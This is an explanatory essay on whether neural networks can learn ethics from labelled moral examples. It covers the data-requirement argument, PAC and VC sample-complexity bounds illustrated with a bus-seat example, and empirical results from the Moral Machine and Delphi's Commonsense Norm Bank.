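# Can machines learn ethics from large numbers of moral examples? The data-requirement argument against deep learning

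## What does the data-requirement argument say?

Machine ethics is the attempt to build machines whose decisions meet moral standards. It concerns machines that act without a person approving each step, such as software that decides on loan applications or a car that drives itself. Researchers mostly take one of two approaches. In a top-down approach, designers give the machine explicit moral rules or principles to apply to each case. In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns moral behaviour from examples or feedback. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey of the field, also includes hybrids of the two.

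The data-requirement argument is an objection to the most popular form of the bottom-up approach, which trains a neural network on a very large number of human moral decisions. Roughly, the objection is that such a network picks up statistical frequencies, that it would need far too many examples, and that training makes the bias in those examples worse.

Berberich and Diepold (2018) point out in *The Virtuous Machine* that riding a bus is not usually a moral matter, but that when an elderly woman gets on and every seat is taken, a seated passenger ought to offer her one. A top-down designer might write this as a rule that passengers must give up their seat if someone who needs one boards and none is free. The designer would then have to define who needs a seat and decide whether the rule binds a passenger with a broken ankle, or a nurse asleep after a night shift. Each answer adds a clause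 to the rule. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), a paper on how software should match kidney donors with patients, lists among the problems of the top-down approach that moral theories are too vague to implement. The bottom-up alternative is to skip the rule, describe many bus rides to people, and record what they think.

### How a network learns from moral examples

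A labelled example is a description of a situation paired with a human judgement or decision about it. For instance, the description might be "A healthy young man stays seated while an elderly woman stands" and the judgement "wrong".

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. For the bus case, a program turns the description into numbers, from which the network computes an output between 0 and 1. The designers read this output as the probability that a person would answer "wrong". The weights start out random, so the first outputs are arbitrary. Suppose the output is 0.30 and the label is "wrong". The training program measures the error with a loss function, commonly the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. In this case the loss is −ln 0.30, or about 1.20. The program then calculates whether slightly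 increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. On the next pass the output might be 0.34 and the loss 1.08. Training repeats this process many times over all the examples.

People disagree about bus seats, and the way the loss function handles disagreement matters for what follows. Say 100 people judge the same description and 80 of them answer "wrong". The average loss for an output *p* is then

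−0.8 ln *p* − 0.2 ln(1 − *p*),

and this is smallest at *p* = 0.8, where the derivative, −0.8/*p* + 0.2/(1 − *p*), equals zero. So training pulls the output towards the share of people who gave that answer. Their reasons never enter the calculation, only their verdicts do.

Designers mainly want a network to generalise, which means giving correct answers on cases that were not in the training data. They usually check this by holding some examples back and testing the network on them afterwards, but the test only measures performance on cases like those held back. A network that does well on unfamiliar bus rides may still fail on a train with reserved seats, or in a country where people show respect for age differently. Machine-learning researchers call this difference between the training cases and the cases met in use distributional shift. Berberich and Diepold expect it to affect moral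 behaviour that a machine learns in one culture and carries into another.

Many current systems learn in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns from very large amounts of text, usually by predicting the next word, without moral labels added for the purpose. In fine-tuning, the pretrained network is trained further on a smaller, chosen set of examples or feedback. A large language model, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, normally goes through both stages, so it has already processed a great deal of writing about buses, manners and old age before it is trained on its first labelled bus ride. The main texts in this dispute date from 2017 and 2018, before such models came into wide use.

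### The proposal

The boldest version comes from *We can train AI to identify good and evil*, a 2018 essay by the technology entrepreneur Ambarish Mitra for the news site Quartz. Mitra starts from Judge Hercules, an imaginary jurist in the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's 1986 book *Law's Empire*. Hercules has superhuman abilities, understands the whole of the law and applies consistent principles of justice to any question. Mitra grants that no such judge will ever exist, but suggests that machine learning might produce something close. He asks the reader to assume that a perfect moral system exists somewhere in human consciousness, since morality derives from humanity. Finding it would then be a matter of collecting and analysing massive amounts of data on what every person thinks is right, how those opinions change from one generation to the next, what goes into moral decisions and how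 those decisions turn out.

Mitra expects this to reduce bias. He argues that people are generally biased because they consider only their own concerns, and a machine that registered the needs of every affected group would presumably avoid this. He has in mind mortgage applications and hiring, and eventually law. Developers could then program the improved morality into all AI systems. He also concedes that a machine relying on human inputs would be "susceptible to human imperfections", and that careless data collection could produce a system representing the worst of humanity. He responds that people should treat AI as a help and not as an end in itself. This doesn't fully resolve the problem, since the people who would have to notice the imperfections are the same people who supplied them.

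A more modest plan had appeared the previous November in *Teaching Morality to Machines* (2017), which Jane Zavalishina, head of the data firm Yandex Data Factory, and Vyacheslav Polonski, a doctoral student at Oxford, wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations. They wanted researchers and ethicists to begin with a top-down step, stating ethical values as quantities and giving machines explicit decision rules. Engineers should then collect enough data to train on, perhaps by crowdsourcing answers to moral dilemmas from millions of people, as MIT's Moral Machine project was doing for self-driving cars. They also asked for more transparency about how engineers quantify values and what the resulting systems do.

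Zavalishina and Polonski acknowledged that ethical norms are hard to standardise and that some dilemmas may have no single best answer. A month later, in *Can we teach morality to machines?*, a longer version of the same piece, Polonski (2017) added that a system might still struggle without enough unbiased data. Critics raised this concern only later.

The most developed defence of the idea that machines can learn ethics from examples is *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), which presents Delphi, a system that learns from people's moral judgements. The paper argues that deep learning owes its success almost entirely to examples, and that learning from people at large avoids having moral authorities dictate the rules. But it requires the set of examples to be "carefully curated and large enough". In effect, the data-requirement argument is that no one can meet this condition.

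### The three premises

Laid out in full, the argument runs:

1. Networks learn the statistical frequencies of their examples, not the reasons or causes behind them.
2. Moral situations vary so much that a network would need prohibitively many labelled examples.
3. The examples carry human bias, and training amplifies it.

Therefore, training on moral decisions will not yield reliable machine ethics.

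"Reliable" here means that the machine's failure rate in use is known to be below a stated limit. If the conclusion is right, a network might still handle most bus rides well, but nobody could count on it to do so.

This three-premise form is a reconstruction from several writers, each of whom holds part of it. REINS's *Can we build artificial moral agents using machine learning?*, a one-paragraph post from October 2018 by a research project at Utrecht University, comes closest to stating it in one place. The post replies directly to Mitra, who hopes for a machine without bias, that machine-learning systems "will copy and likely magnify" the biases of whoever supplies the training set. It adds that these systems handle statistical relations well but causal relations badly, and that confusing the two is itself a major source of bias. A further objection, that morality is not simply whatever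 a huge set of examples has in common, concerns what morality is and would stand however good the data were. The post doesn't discuss how many examples a network would need, and it appeals to "every experience we have with such systems" without citing any. It is therefore a useful statement of the position but provides little evidence for it.

Other writers share the REINS author's view that networks learn frequencies rather than reasons. *The Ethics of Deep Learning AI and the Epistemic Opacity Dilemma* (2020), published on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association (APA), describes deep learning systems as "essentially statistical pattern finders" that do a kind of repeated curve fitting. Pereira, a computer scientist who has spent years programming moral reasoning by other means, does not object to machine ethics as such. But he goes further in *The Carousel of Ethical Machinery*,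 arguing that pattern-recognising machines cannot reason counterfactually, that is, work out what would have followed had someone acted differently, and that for them "the future mimics the past". He points to programs that help American judges decide on parole by matching a prisoner's profile, including age and ethnicity, against the records of people released earlier. These programs put the prisoner in a statistical category, and nobody considers the case individually.

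Suppose a network is trained on examples of when to give up a seat on a bus, and most of the elderly passengers in those examples carry a walking stick. A network whose output depends on the stick will get nearly all of those examples right, but it won't recommend offering a seat to a woman who is about to faint and has no stick. A person who knows *why* people offer their seats would not make that mistake.

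The calculation with the 80 people out of 100 gives this premise only limited support, because it covers only descriptions in the training data. For a new description, the output depends on what the weights came to compute while fitting the old ones, which might be the presence of a stick or something much closer to need. Pereira's parole programs don't settle the matter either, because they predict how released prisoners will behave and were never meant to learn moral judgement. Experiments are needed to find out whether networks trained on moral judgements learn more than surface features.

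The clearest remarks on the supply of data come from supporters of the learning approach. Berberich and Diepold follow Aristotle in thinking that practical wisdom comes from experience of particular situations, so nobody could write it into a machine as general rules. One of their proposals is to have machines imitate admirable people. A program observes how an admirable person behaves, infers the reward function (a numerical score for outcomes) that would best explain the behaviour, and then trains a machine to pursue the same reward. This requires records of admirable people acting in many realistic situations. Berberich and Diepold consider Plutarch, the Bible and reports about Muhammad, and conclude that the available data sets are "most probably too small" for robust imitation, besides describing situations unlike modern ones. They propose crowdsourcing behaviour on a set of benchmark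 situations instead, though ordinary contributors do not always act well.

Berberich and Diepold don't estimate how many records would be enough, so "too small" is a judgement. Their other point about data seems stronger. Morally extreme situations matter most for safety but are very rare, so a machine learning in the real world would have to train for a very long time before it behaved stably in them. For example, a bus company could gather many ordinary seat disputes in a week, but hardly any cases in which one passenger attacks another and the machine has to respond. Staging such situations would be morally questionable, and removing the danger would make them unrealistic. Berberich and Diepold think realistic simulation might be the best option left.

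Variety adds to the difficulty. If a bus ride is described by ten yes-or-no features (is the standing passenger elderly, is the seated one injured, is the next stop close?), there are 1,024 possible rides. With twenty features there are 1,048,576, and nobody is going to label them all. A network that generalises does not need every combination, though the argument would succeed if networks could only tabulate frequencies ride by ride. The second premise therefore gets much of its support from the first, because the less a network learns of the reasons behind the labels, the more labelled rides it needs. The kidney-exchange paper makes the same connection when it calls for data "large and varied enough" to teach genuine principles rather than surface features that predict people's judgements only within the training set.

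The REINS author asserts that a network will copy the bias in its training data and says it will likely amplify it too. Suppose the people labelling bus rides condemn 60% of the young men who stay seated and only 40% of the young women who do so in the same circumstances. A network that copies this bias will reproduce the gap of 20 percentage points. If it amplifies the bias, its predictions will be more skewed than the data, condemning, say, 75% of the men and 25% of the women. Zavalishina and Polonski report a similar concern among other writers, that naive use of algorithms could amplify structural discrimination.

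Mitra countered that pooling everyone's opinions removes bias. This is partly right, because averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, such as each passenger's preference for their own seat. But it doesn't correct errors that most people share, and a million more labels from the same population will have the same skew. So even someone who could obtain enough examples would still have to address shared bias.

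### Practical or in principle?

Some philosophers object to moral machines for reasons unrelated to the supply of data. Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, argues that the project of building ethics into machines rests on a flawed understanding of ethics. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) argues against bottom-up systems using Turing's proof that no single procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever finish (the halting problem). If either argument succeeds, it applies even to a network with unlimited and perfectly fair examples.

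The data-requirement argument is a claim about what is practical. Its premise that networks need "prohibitively many" labeled examples stops being true if labels become cheap enough or networks learn from few enough of them. Researchers can measure amplification and perhaps reduce it. The premise about frequencies is harder to classify, because its defenders tend to shift between two readings. When Pereira writes that these machines are "unable" to reason about alternatives, he could mean that no network could ever learn to, which would require a proof, or that networks trained in the usual way do not, which requires only tests. The argument needs only the weaker reading, and on that reading test results can count against it. If a network judged unfamiliar bus rides well after a few thousand examples, the result would seriously weaken the data-requirement argument, but Sparrow could accept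 it without changing his own argument.

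## How many moral examples does learning theory ask for?

The second premise of the data-requirement argument, that a network would need prohibitively many labelled examples, doesn't specify how many. Learning theory can supply a number. It is the mathematical study of how well a learner will do on new cases, given how many cases it has seen and what kinds of rule it can learn. Two papers have applied its results to ethics. In *Towards Provably Moral AI Agents in Bottom-Up Learning Frameworks*, Shaw, Stöckel and colleagues (2018) took up Francesca Rossi's question of whether anyone could put morality into a machine by statistical learning and still prove that nothing morally wrong will happen. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) asked how many labelled examples of courage a machine would need to see before it could recognise courage in unfamiliar actions.

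Both rely on probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a framework that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984.

### The PAC bound

In the bus example, a fixed list of yes-or-no features describes each ride. A rule is any way of labeling every possible description "wrong" or "not wrong". The hypothesis space H is the set of rules the learner could end up with, and |H| is the number of rules in it. A rule's error is the share of rides it mislabels when the rides come at random from the same source as the training examples.

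The designers then choose ε, the largest error they will accept, and δ, the largest risk they will accept that the learned rule's error exceeds ε. Their confidence is 1 − δ. In general, they can't set either ε or δ to zero. Servedio (2025) explains in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* that a learner might have to see every possible case to rule out mistakes on very rare ones, and that a random sample can always be unrepresentative by chance. The number of examples a learner needs for a given ε and δ is its sample complexity.

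If the hypothesis space is finite and one of its rules labels every ride correctly, this many examples is enough:

*n* = (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)).

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) give the proof in their textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*. A rule is bad if its error is above ε. The chance that a bad rule gets one random ride right is below 1 − ε, so the chance that it gets *n* right in a row is below (1 − ε)^*n*, which is at most e^(−ε*n*). With ε = 0.01, a bad rule has up to a 37% chance of getting 100 rides all right, but at most about a 1 in 23,000 chance of getting 1,000 all right. There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them gets all *n* rides right is at most |H|e^(−ε*n*). Setting this equal to δ and solving for *n* gives the formula. With that many examples, a learner that picks a rule fitting all of them avoids every bad rule with confidence 1 − δ.

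The required number of examples grows only with the logarithm of |H|, so doubling the number of rules adds just (ln 2)/ε examples, which is 69 when ε is 0.01. At the same ε, raising confidence from 95% to 99.9% adds only 391 examples. Improving accuracy has a much larger effect, because halving ε doubles the total.

Shaw and colleagues treat moral learning as approximating a function from contexts to actions. In their example, the context is an epidemic, with features such as how deadly and contagious the disease is, and the actions include isolating patients or giving them an unsafe vaccine. The learner estimates how good each action would be and picks the best. A learner with *d* adjustable parameters, each with *k* possible settings, can represent at most *k*^*d* rules, so ln |H| is at most *d* ln *k*. The number of examples in the bound therefore grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

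### Twenty features

As before, 20 yes-or-no features give 1,048,576 possible rides. Suppose the designers want at most 1% error (ε = 0.01) with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05).

If the designers assume nothing about morality, they have to allow every possible rule. Each of the 1,048,576 possible rides could be wrong or not wrong independently of the others, so there are 2^1,048,576 rules. The natural logarithm of that number is about 726,817, which makes the bound about 72.7 million examples. This is far more than the number of possible rides, partly because a random sample repeats common rides many times before some of the rare ones appear once.

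Suppose they assume the right rule is a weighted sum. Each feature gets one of 256 possible weights, positive or negative, and staying seated is wrong if the weights of the features present add up to more than zero. There are 256^20 = 2^160 such rules, and the bound falls to about 11,400 examples.

A still narrower assumption is that the right rule is a conjunction, such as "wrong if the standing passenger is elderly, the seated one is uninjured and the next stop is far away". Servedio uses conjunctions as his introductory example of a learnable class. A conjunction can require each of the 20 features to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it, so there are 3^20 conjunctions, about 3.5 billion. The bound is then about 2,500 examples.

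| Rules in the hypothesis space | Bound with 20 features | Bound with 30 features |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions | 2,500 | 3,600 |
| Weighted sums, 256 levels per weight | 11,400 | 16,900 |
| Any rule at all | 72.7 million | 74.4 billion |

Every row of the 20-feature column uses the same rides, features and required accuracy. The number of examples ranges from thousands to tens of millions because the rows make different assumptions about which rules are possible, not because the subject is morality. This matters for the second premise, which appeals to how much moral situations vary. Each extra feature doubles the bound for a learner that assumes nothing about the rule, but adds only about 550 examples for a learner that assumes the rule is a weighted sum.

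The assumption might be false. Suppose one feature records whether a seated passenger says the next seat is taken rather than free, and another records whether it is taken. He lies when exactly one of these features is present. No weighted sum can express this rule, because each feature alone must push the total above zero, and both together then push it higher still, even though he is telling the truth. If the four combinations are equally common, every weighted sum misjudges at least a quarter of the cases, however many examples the learner sees. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call this part of the error the "approximation error". It comes from the choice of hypothesis space and doesn't depend on the sample. Making the space larger reduces it, but raises the number of examples needed to choose well within the space.

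Disagreement between people causes a different problem. When 80 people out of 100 answer "wrong", as in the earlier example, no rule can match all their labels, so the formula above doesn't apply. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a separate bound, (2/ε²) ln(2|H|/δ), which guarantees only that the error is within ε of the best rule's error in the hypothesis space. For weighted sums, it comes to about 2.3 million examples, roughly 200 times the earlier figure. Designers could ask many people about each ride and use the majority verdict as the label, but they would need many judgements per label. They could also accept an error within 5 percentage points of the best rule's, which lowers the bound to about 92,000. Defenders of the second premise might do better to appeal to disagreement than to variety.

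### Why a learner needs assumptions

The no-free-lunch theorem implies that even a cleverer learner can't do without assumptions. Stenseke illustrates it with a machine that predicts whether each of three days will be sunny or rainy, which allows eight possible weather histories. A forecaster who always predicts sun makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two in another three, and three in the last. A forecaster who starts with sun and then predicts the previous day's weather has the same record, with no mistakes if all three days are sunny and three if the weather is rain, sun, rain. Every other method has this record too, so if all eight histories are equally likely, every method is wrong half the time on average.

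Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a version for learning from labelled examples. For any learner given fewer examples than half the number of possible cases, there is some source of cases, with a rule that labels them perfectly, on which the learner has at least a 1 in 7 chance of an error of 1/8 or more. With 20 features, the result applies to every training set of fewer than 524,288 rides.

The proof uses a set of rides twice as large as the number of examples, so the learner sees at most half of them. For any unseen ride, the possible rules can be grouped into pairs that agree on every other ride and disagree on this one. Both rules in a pair give the examples the same labels, so any answer the learner gives for the unseen ride is wrong under one of them. A learner with no assumptions therefore does need a huge amount of data, and the requirement isn't just a product of a loose formula.

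A learner gets past this with an inductive bias, meaning the assumptions by which it prefers some rules over others that fit the data equally well. How much the theorem matters in practice depends on whether the true rule could be any rule at all. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) states the theorem for a uniform distribution over all labellings, nearly all of which have no pattern. A rule with no pattern would have to be taught case by case. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) concludes that the theorem's practical relevance depends on which problems the real world contains and how well they suit the learner's bias. People learn bus manners from far fewer than half a million rides, so the rules they follow presumably have a good deal of structure.

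Shaw and colleagues are more pessimistic. They accept that neural networks may succeed because they implicitly favour functions that occur in nature, but they consider this restriction "far too vague to make any guarantees" about moral actions. They use an artificial map to show the value of a bias that better matches the problem. Each point on the map stands for a context, and each coloured region for the right action. A standard neural network and a learner that gives each point the action of its nearest prototype both fitted the same sample points without error, but the network made more mistakes on the rest of the map. However, Shaw and colleagues had drawn the map from regions around central points, which matches the assumption built into the prototype learner, and nobody has a comparable map of morality against which to check such an assumption.

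### Infinitely many rules

The formula fails if the hypothesis space is infinite, as it is when weights can vary continuously. One fix is to count only the values that a computer can store. But the number of rules is a poor measure of how hard they are to learn. For example, there are infinitely many rules of the form "wrong to stay seated if the standing passenger is younger than *a* years", where *a* can be any real number. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that (1/ε) ln(2/δ) examples are still enough to learn any of them. With the same ε and δ as before, that is 369 examples.

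A better measure is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which captures how flexible the rules are. A hypothesis space shatters a set of cases if it contains a rule for every possible way of labelling them. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set it can shatter. Stenseke's example is straight lines that separate points on a plane. Three points have eight possible labellings, and lines can produce all eight if the points are suitably placed. Lines cannot do this for any set of four points, so their VC dimension is 3. For the bus rides, the VC dimension is 20 for the weighted sums and 1,048,576 for the space of all rules.

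In this version the number of examples needed is proportional to

(VC dimension + ln(1/δ))/ε.

Stenseke reports that Hanneke proved in 2016 that this formula is optimal up to a constant factor. The formula omits that constant, so it gives the scale of the requirement rather than an exact number of examples. A hypothesis space is learnable from any source of cases if and only if its VC dimension is finite.

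VC dimension often equals the number of parameters, but Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a rule based on a sine wave that has one parameter and infinite VC dimension. So counting parameters, as Shaw and colleagues do, can give a badly wrong estimate of how flexible a learner is.

### What the guarantee covers

The theorem shows that the number of examples given by the PAC formula is *sufficient*, and a learner may get by with fewer. Shaw and colleagues call the formula a lower bound on the required number of examples, which is easy to misread. They also say that far fewer may be enough in practice, although nobody can guarantee this without knowing more about the hypothesis space.

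The figure of 72.7 million examples for unrestricted rules can be far more than a learner needs. If all 1,048,576 rides were equally common, a learner that memorised its examples would have seen 99% of them after about 4.8 million random rides. The formula gives a number 15 times as large because it has to hold for every possible source, including those in which a great many rare rides together make up a few per cent of the total. Stenseke distinguishes the sample complexity for one particular source from the sample complexity for all possible sources, and a bus company needs only the former, for its own passengers.

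The guarantee also requires new cases to come from the same source as the training examples. If the source changes, which is called distributional shift, the guarantee no longer holds, and another million examples from the old source won't restore it. Servedio compares this to an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, describe the requirement as a substantial "uniformity of nature" assumption.

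The error is also an average over all rides, but some ethical mistakes are worse than others. If one passenger attacks another on one ride in a thousand, a rule that gets every attack wrong and everything else right has an error of 0.1%, well within the 1% limit. To be confident of a rule that handles at least nine attacks in ten, the designers would need ε = 0.0001, which raises the bound for weighted sums from 11,400 examples to about 1.1 million. Berberich and Diepold worried about rare, extreme cases for this sort of reason, and this calculation supports their concern.

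Finally, even with enough examples, a computer may be unable to find the right rule in a reasonable time. According to Stenseke, learning a weighted sum is computationally easy when some weighted sum fits the labels perfectly. When none does, as with labels from people who disagree, finding the best one is NP-hard, so no known method solves every instance efficiently. This is again a worst-case result, and practical methods often find good rules without finding the best one.

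### Why the bounds predict deep networks badly

These formulas greatly overestimate how many examples neural networks need. For a small network with a million weights, each set to one of 256 levels, the PAC bound is about 555 million examples for an error of at most 1% (ε = 0.01). CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, contains 60,000 small pictures in ten classes. If a network of this size fitted every one of them, the formula would guarantee an error below about 9,200%. Researchers call such a bound vacuous, because an error rate can't exceed 100% anyway. In practice, networks fit their training pictures perfectly and still do well on new ones.

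An experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) shows why the classical explanation fails. The researchers replaced the labels of the CIFAR-10 training pictures with random ones, kept the training settings the same, and found that the networks still fitted the training set perfectly. These networks were wrong on 90% of new pictures, the same as guessing among ten classes. Networks with the same hypothesis space, and so the same |H| and VC dimension, generalise well when the labels are real, so neither quantity can explain the difference. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) cites a 2019 proof by Nagarajan and Kolter that tighter calculation won't help, since any bound that covers every rule in a set fixed before seeing the data will be vacuous if the set includes rules that memorise noise. *From Approximation to Emergence*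 (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes VC theory as correct but its worst-case guarantees as often too coarse for practice.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that a different theorem, itself decades old, handles these cases. Instead of excluding rules, it gives each rule *h* a weight P(*h*) before anyone looks at the data, with the weights adding up to at most 1. With confidence 1 − δ, the error of *h* on new cases then exceeds its error on the training examples by at most

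√((ln(1/P(*h*)) + ln(1/δ))/(2*n*)).

The weight of the rule the learner found has replaced the size of the hypothesis space in the inequality. For example, we could allow all 2^1,048,576 rules for the bus rides, but share half of the total weight equally among the conjunctions and spread the other half over the remaining rules. If a conjunction fits the data, about 128,000 examples are enough to guarantee at most 1% error. With equal weights for all rules, the same inequality would require 3.6 billion. Wilson calls this kind of preference a soft inductive bias. For real networks, he proposes giving more weight to rules that compress into a small file, and reports that bounds of this type have given meaningful guarantees for models with billions of parameters.

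Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt that the puzzle is solved. In the classical theory, they argue, a theorem links the simplicity of a whole class of rules to good generalisation. Newer explanations define simplicity as some property of the individual trained model, such as small weights or a short description, but have no theorem linking that property to generalisation. Wilson's inequality looks like a theorem of the right kind, at least for description length. But it assumes that training has found a rule with a high weight, and doesn't explain why training would find one. Designers can check this only after training, by measuring how well the model fits and how far it compresses. The inequality also still assumes that new cases resemble the old ones.

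Learning theory currently gives no way to calculate in advance how many moral examples a deep network would need. The 555 million figure therefore doesn't support the second premise, and the 11,400 figure refutes it only if the network behaves like a learner of weighted sums. A modest number could be enough if moral judgements follow compressible patterns and networks tend to find them. Testing this requires training networks on moral judgements and measuring the results.

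### Is the number of examples the real difficulty?

Shaw and colleagues prove that moral learning is possible under the right conditions, but they conclude that finding a suitable model and collecting enough samples may take more work than writing top-down moral rules, which learning was supposed to avoid. They propose dropping the demand for proof and instead holding machines to the standard that people meet.

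They have a point about the model, because designers must already know something about the right moral rule to justify a small hypothesis space. But they need to know much less than the rule itself. The designers who assumed a weighted sum never had to decide how to weigh a broken ankle against old age. They left 2^160 possibilities open and used the examples to select one. A top-down designer would have had to set all 20 weights by hand.

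Stenseke thinks the real difficulty is justifying the moral assumptions that a learner needs before it can learn at all, not the number of examples. He quotes Karl Popper, who wrote in 1962 that the architects of an induction machine must decide beforehand what counts as similar in its world. On the number of examples, Stenseke notes that learning systems with clever biases, large data sets and computing power keep doing what had seemed impossible, and that theorists lack rigorous explanations for this success.

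In the case of the lying passenger, designers could repair the weighted sum by adding a feature for "what he says is false", and the learner would then need only about 550 more examples. But the designers, not the machine, would have made the moral judgement that truthfulness may matter on a bus. Designers who leave ethnicity off the list of features have likewise decided that it should make no difference.

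Stenseke's argument is strongest when people choose the features by hand, because we can then ask them to defend their choices. A deep network that reads ordinary descriptions learns its own features, and its inductive bias comes from its architecture, its training method and any pretraining. Engineers mostly choose these because they work well on other tasks. The resulting bias may well reduce the number of moral examples the network needs, but it also affects which moral cases the network treats as alike, and nobody has justified it on moral grounds.

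## How far has training on moral judgements got, and with how much data?

Researchers have been training networks on moral judgements for about twenty years. The philosopher Marcello Guarini described a tiny early one in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases* (2006). He trained it to classify short cases of one person killing another or letting them die as acceptable or unacceptable. He wanted to test a suggestion by the philosopher Jonathan Dancy that people could learn and reason about morality without general principles. Guarini concluded that a network could classify some nontrivial cases without using any principle, but that principles best explain how people reclassify a case they have already judged.

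Guarini worked with dozens of cases, which combined a few acts, motives and consequences. His network shows that learning from moral examples can work on a very small scale, but it gives little idea of how much data a wider range of situations would need.

### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine, the MIT website that Zavalishina and Polonski cited as an example of crowdsourcing, collected data on a far larger scale. It showed visitors a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and asked which of two groups the car should spare. Each session had 13 dilemmas. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) gives an early count of 1,303,778 participants and 18,254,285 choices, about 14 each. The collection later grew to roughly 40 million decisions from more than 200 countries. The dilemmas combined twenty kinds of character, such as a girl, a female doctor or a dog, with details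 such as whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, so visitors faced millions of different dilemmas.

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim et al., 2018) fitted a hierarchical Bayesian model to decisions from the site. The model describes each character by a set of features, so a girl is human, female and young. Each participant has a weight for every feature, and the value of an option is the weighted sum of its features. If swerving has a value of 1.2 for a participant and staying has a value of 0.4, the probability that the participant swerves is 1/(1 + e^−0.8), or 69%.

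Thirteen answers are too few to determine one person's weights precisely. The model therefore assumes that the weights of people in the same culture follow a normal distribution around a group average, and uses that distribution to estimate what the person's own answers don't settle. It also allows the weights to be correlated, since someone who gives a high weight to pregnant women will probably give a high weight to infants.

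Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020), in *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, tested whether a deep network would do better than a Bayesian model when participants' weights are not normally distributed. They simulated the participants to control how the weights were distributed. The network trained on between 25 and 2,000 simulated people with eight answers each, or at most 16,000 answers. More participants generally improved its accuracy, although it sometimes did slightly worse with 1,000 than with fewer. When the weights were skewed, the network beat the Bayesian model, even though the Bayesian model had the true group average and correlations.

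This is weak evidence about human morality, because every simulated person decided by a weighted sum of the same features. The experiment shows that a network can recover such a rule from a few thousand answers, but testing whether people follow one requires data on real decisions.

### Where networks overtake simpler models

In *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) used about 12.5 million real Moral Machine decisions, all about an empty car that must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. They trained each model on 80% of the decisions and tested it on the rest. Their best simple model was a weighted sum with 22 weights: one for each kind of character, one for making the car swerve and one for crossing illegally. It correctly predicted 76.3% of the test decisions. A neural network with three layers of 32 units correctly predicted 77.4%.

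The network needed a lot of data to gain that lead of 1.1 percentage points. When trained on about as many decisions as a large laboratory experiment collects, the network did worse than the weighted sum, which already performed very well. The network moved ahead at around 100,000 decisions and then levelled off, gaining very little from the other 12 million. For comparison, the learning-theory bound that allows for disagreement would require about 2.5 million decisions to choose 22 weights, each with 256 possible levels.

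A network trained on 80% of 100,000 decisions can have seen only a small fraction of the millions of possible dilemmas. So, at least for this one kind of situation, the designers didn't need a label for every dilemma.

The network also learned patterns that nobody had given it. The weighted sum had a penalty for crossing illegally and another for swerving, and together they could outweigh the difference between a person and a cat. In one dilemma, the weighted sum predicted that 41% of participants would save a pregnant woman crossing illegally over a cat crossing legally. The network predicted 80%, and the actual figure was 78%. Agrawal and colleagues then raised the weighted sum's accuracy to 77.1% by adding six features, such as whether the dilemma sets humans against animals or old people against young ones. Giving the network the same features helped only when it had little data, which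 suggests that it had already learned them from the larger sets.

The three researchers repeated the exercise in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) with 15.2 million decisions, and added features until the weighted sum matched the network's accuracy of 76.8%. They also calculated a ceiling of 80.4%, which is the accuracy of a table that records how people answered each dilemma and always predicts the more common answer. This ceiling is slightly generous, because the table is built from the same decisions it predicts. At least 19.6 of the network's 23.2 percentage points of error therefore come from people disagreeing with each other, and more examples would not remove them.

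In one case the network's prediction was probably more accurate than the data. Of 649 people who faced one dilemma, 99.4% chose to kill four humans to save a dog and three cats. In 44 closely similar dilemmas, only 11% to 26% chose to kill the humans. The network predicted 17% for the first dilemma. Agrawal and colleagues think the 99.4% is noise, and it's hard to think of a better explanation.

### Delphi and the Commonsense Norm Bank

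Moral Machine dilemmas all have the same plot, but Delphi, the system presented in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, takes descriptions of everyday situations in ordinary English and returns a judgement such as "it's rude". Its builders trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains 1,670,620 examples on subjects from ghosting a friend to not giving up a seat on a bus. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) is the journal version of the work and includes comparisons to newer language models.

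The Norm Bank combines existing data sets. About 87% of it, or 1.45 million examples, comes from Social Chemistry. To build that data set, crowdworkers read situations from Reddit forums, an advice column and a collection of short stories, and wrote rules of thumb about them, such as that it's rude to run a blender at 5am. Moral Stories, whose short narratives each have a moral and an immoral ending, supplied 144,000 examples. The Social Bias Inference Corpus, which covers offensive online posts, supplied 28,242, and the ETHICS benchmark 20,948. The remaining 28,296 are questions about which of two situations is more acceptable.

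Delphi's 1.7 million training examples overstate how many judgements people made. Its builders used a program to turn Social Chemistry's roughly 292,000 rules of thumb into about 1.45 million examples, or roughly five per rule. For instance, they negated "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" to get a statement that Delphi should reject, turned statements into questions, added background to bare actions and varied the grammar. Anyone who uses Delphi to estimate the cost of moral training data should count the 292,000 rules, not the examples generated from them. The labels also came mostly from educated white crowdworkers in the United States.

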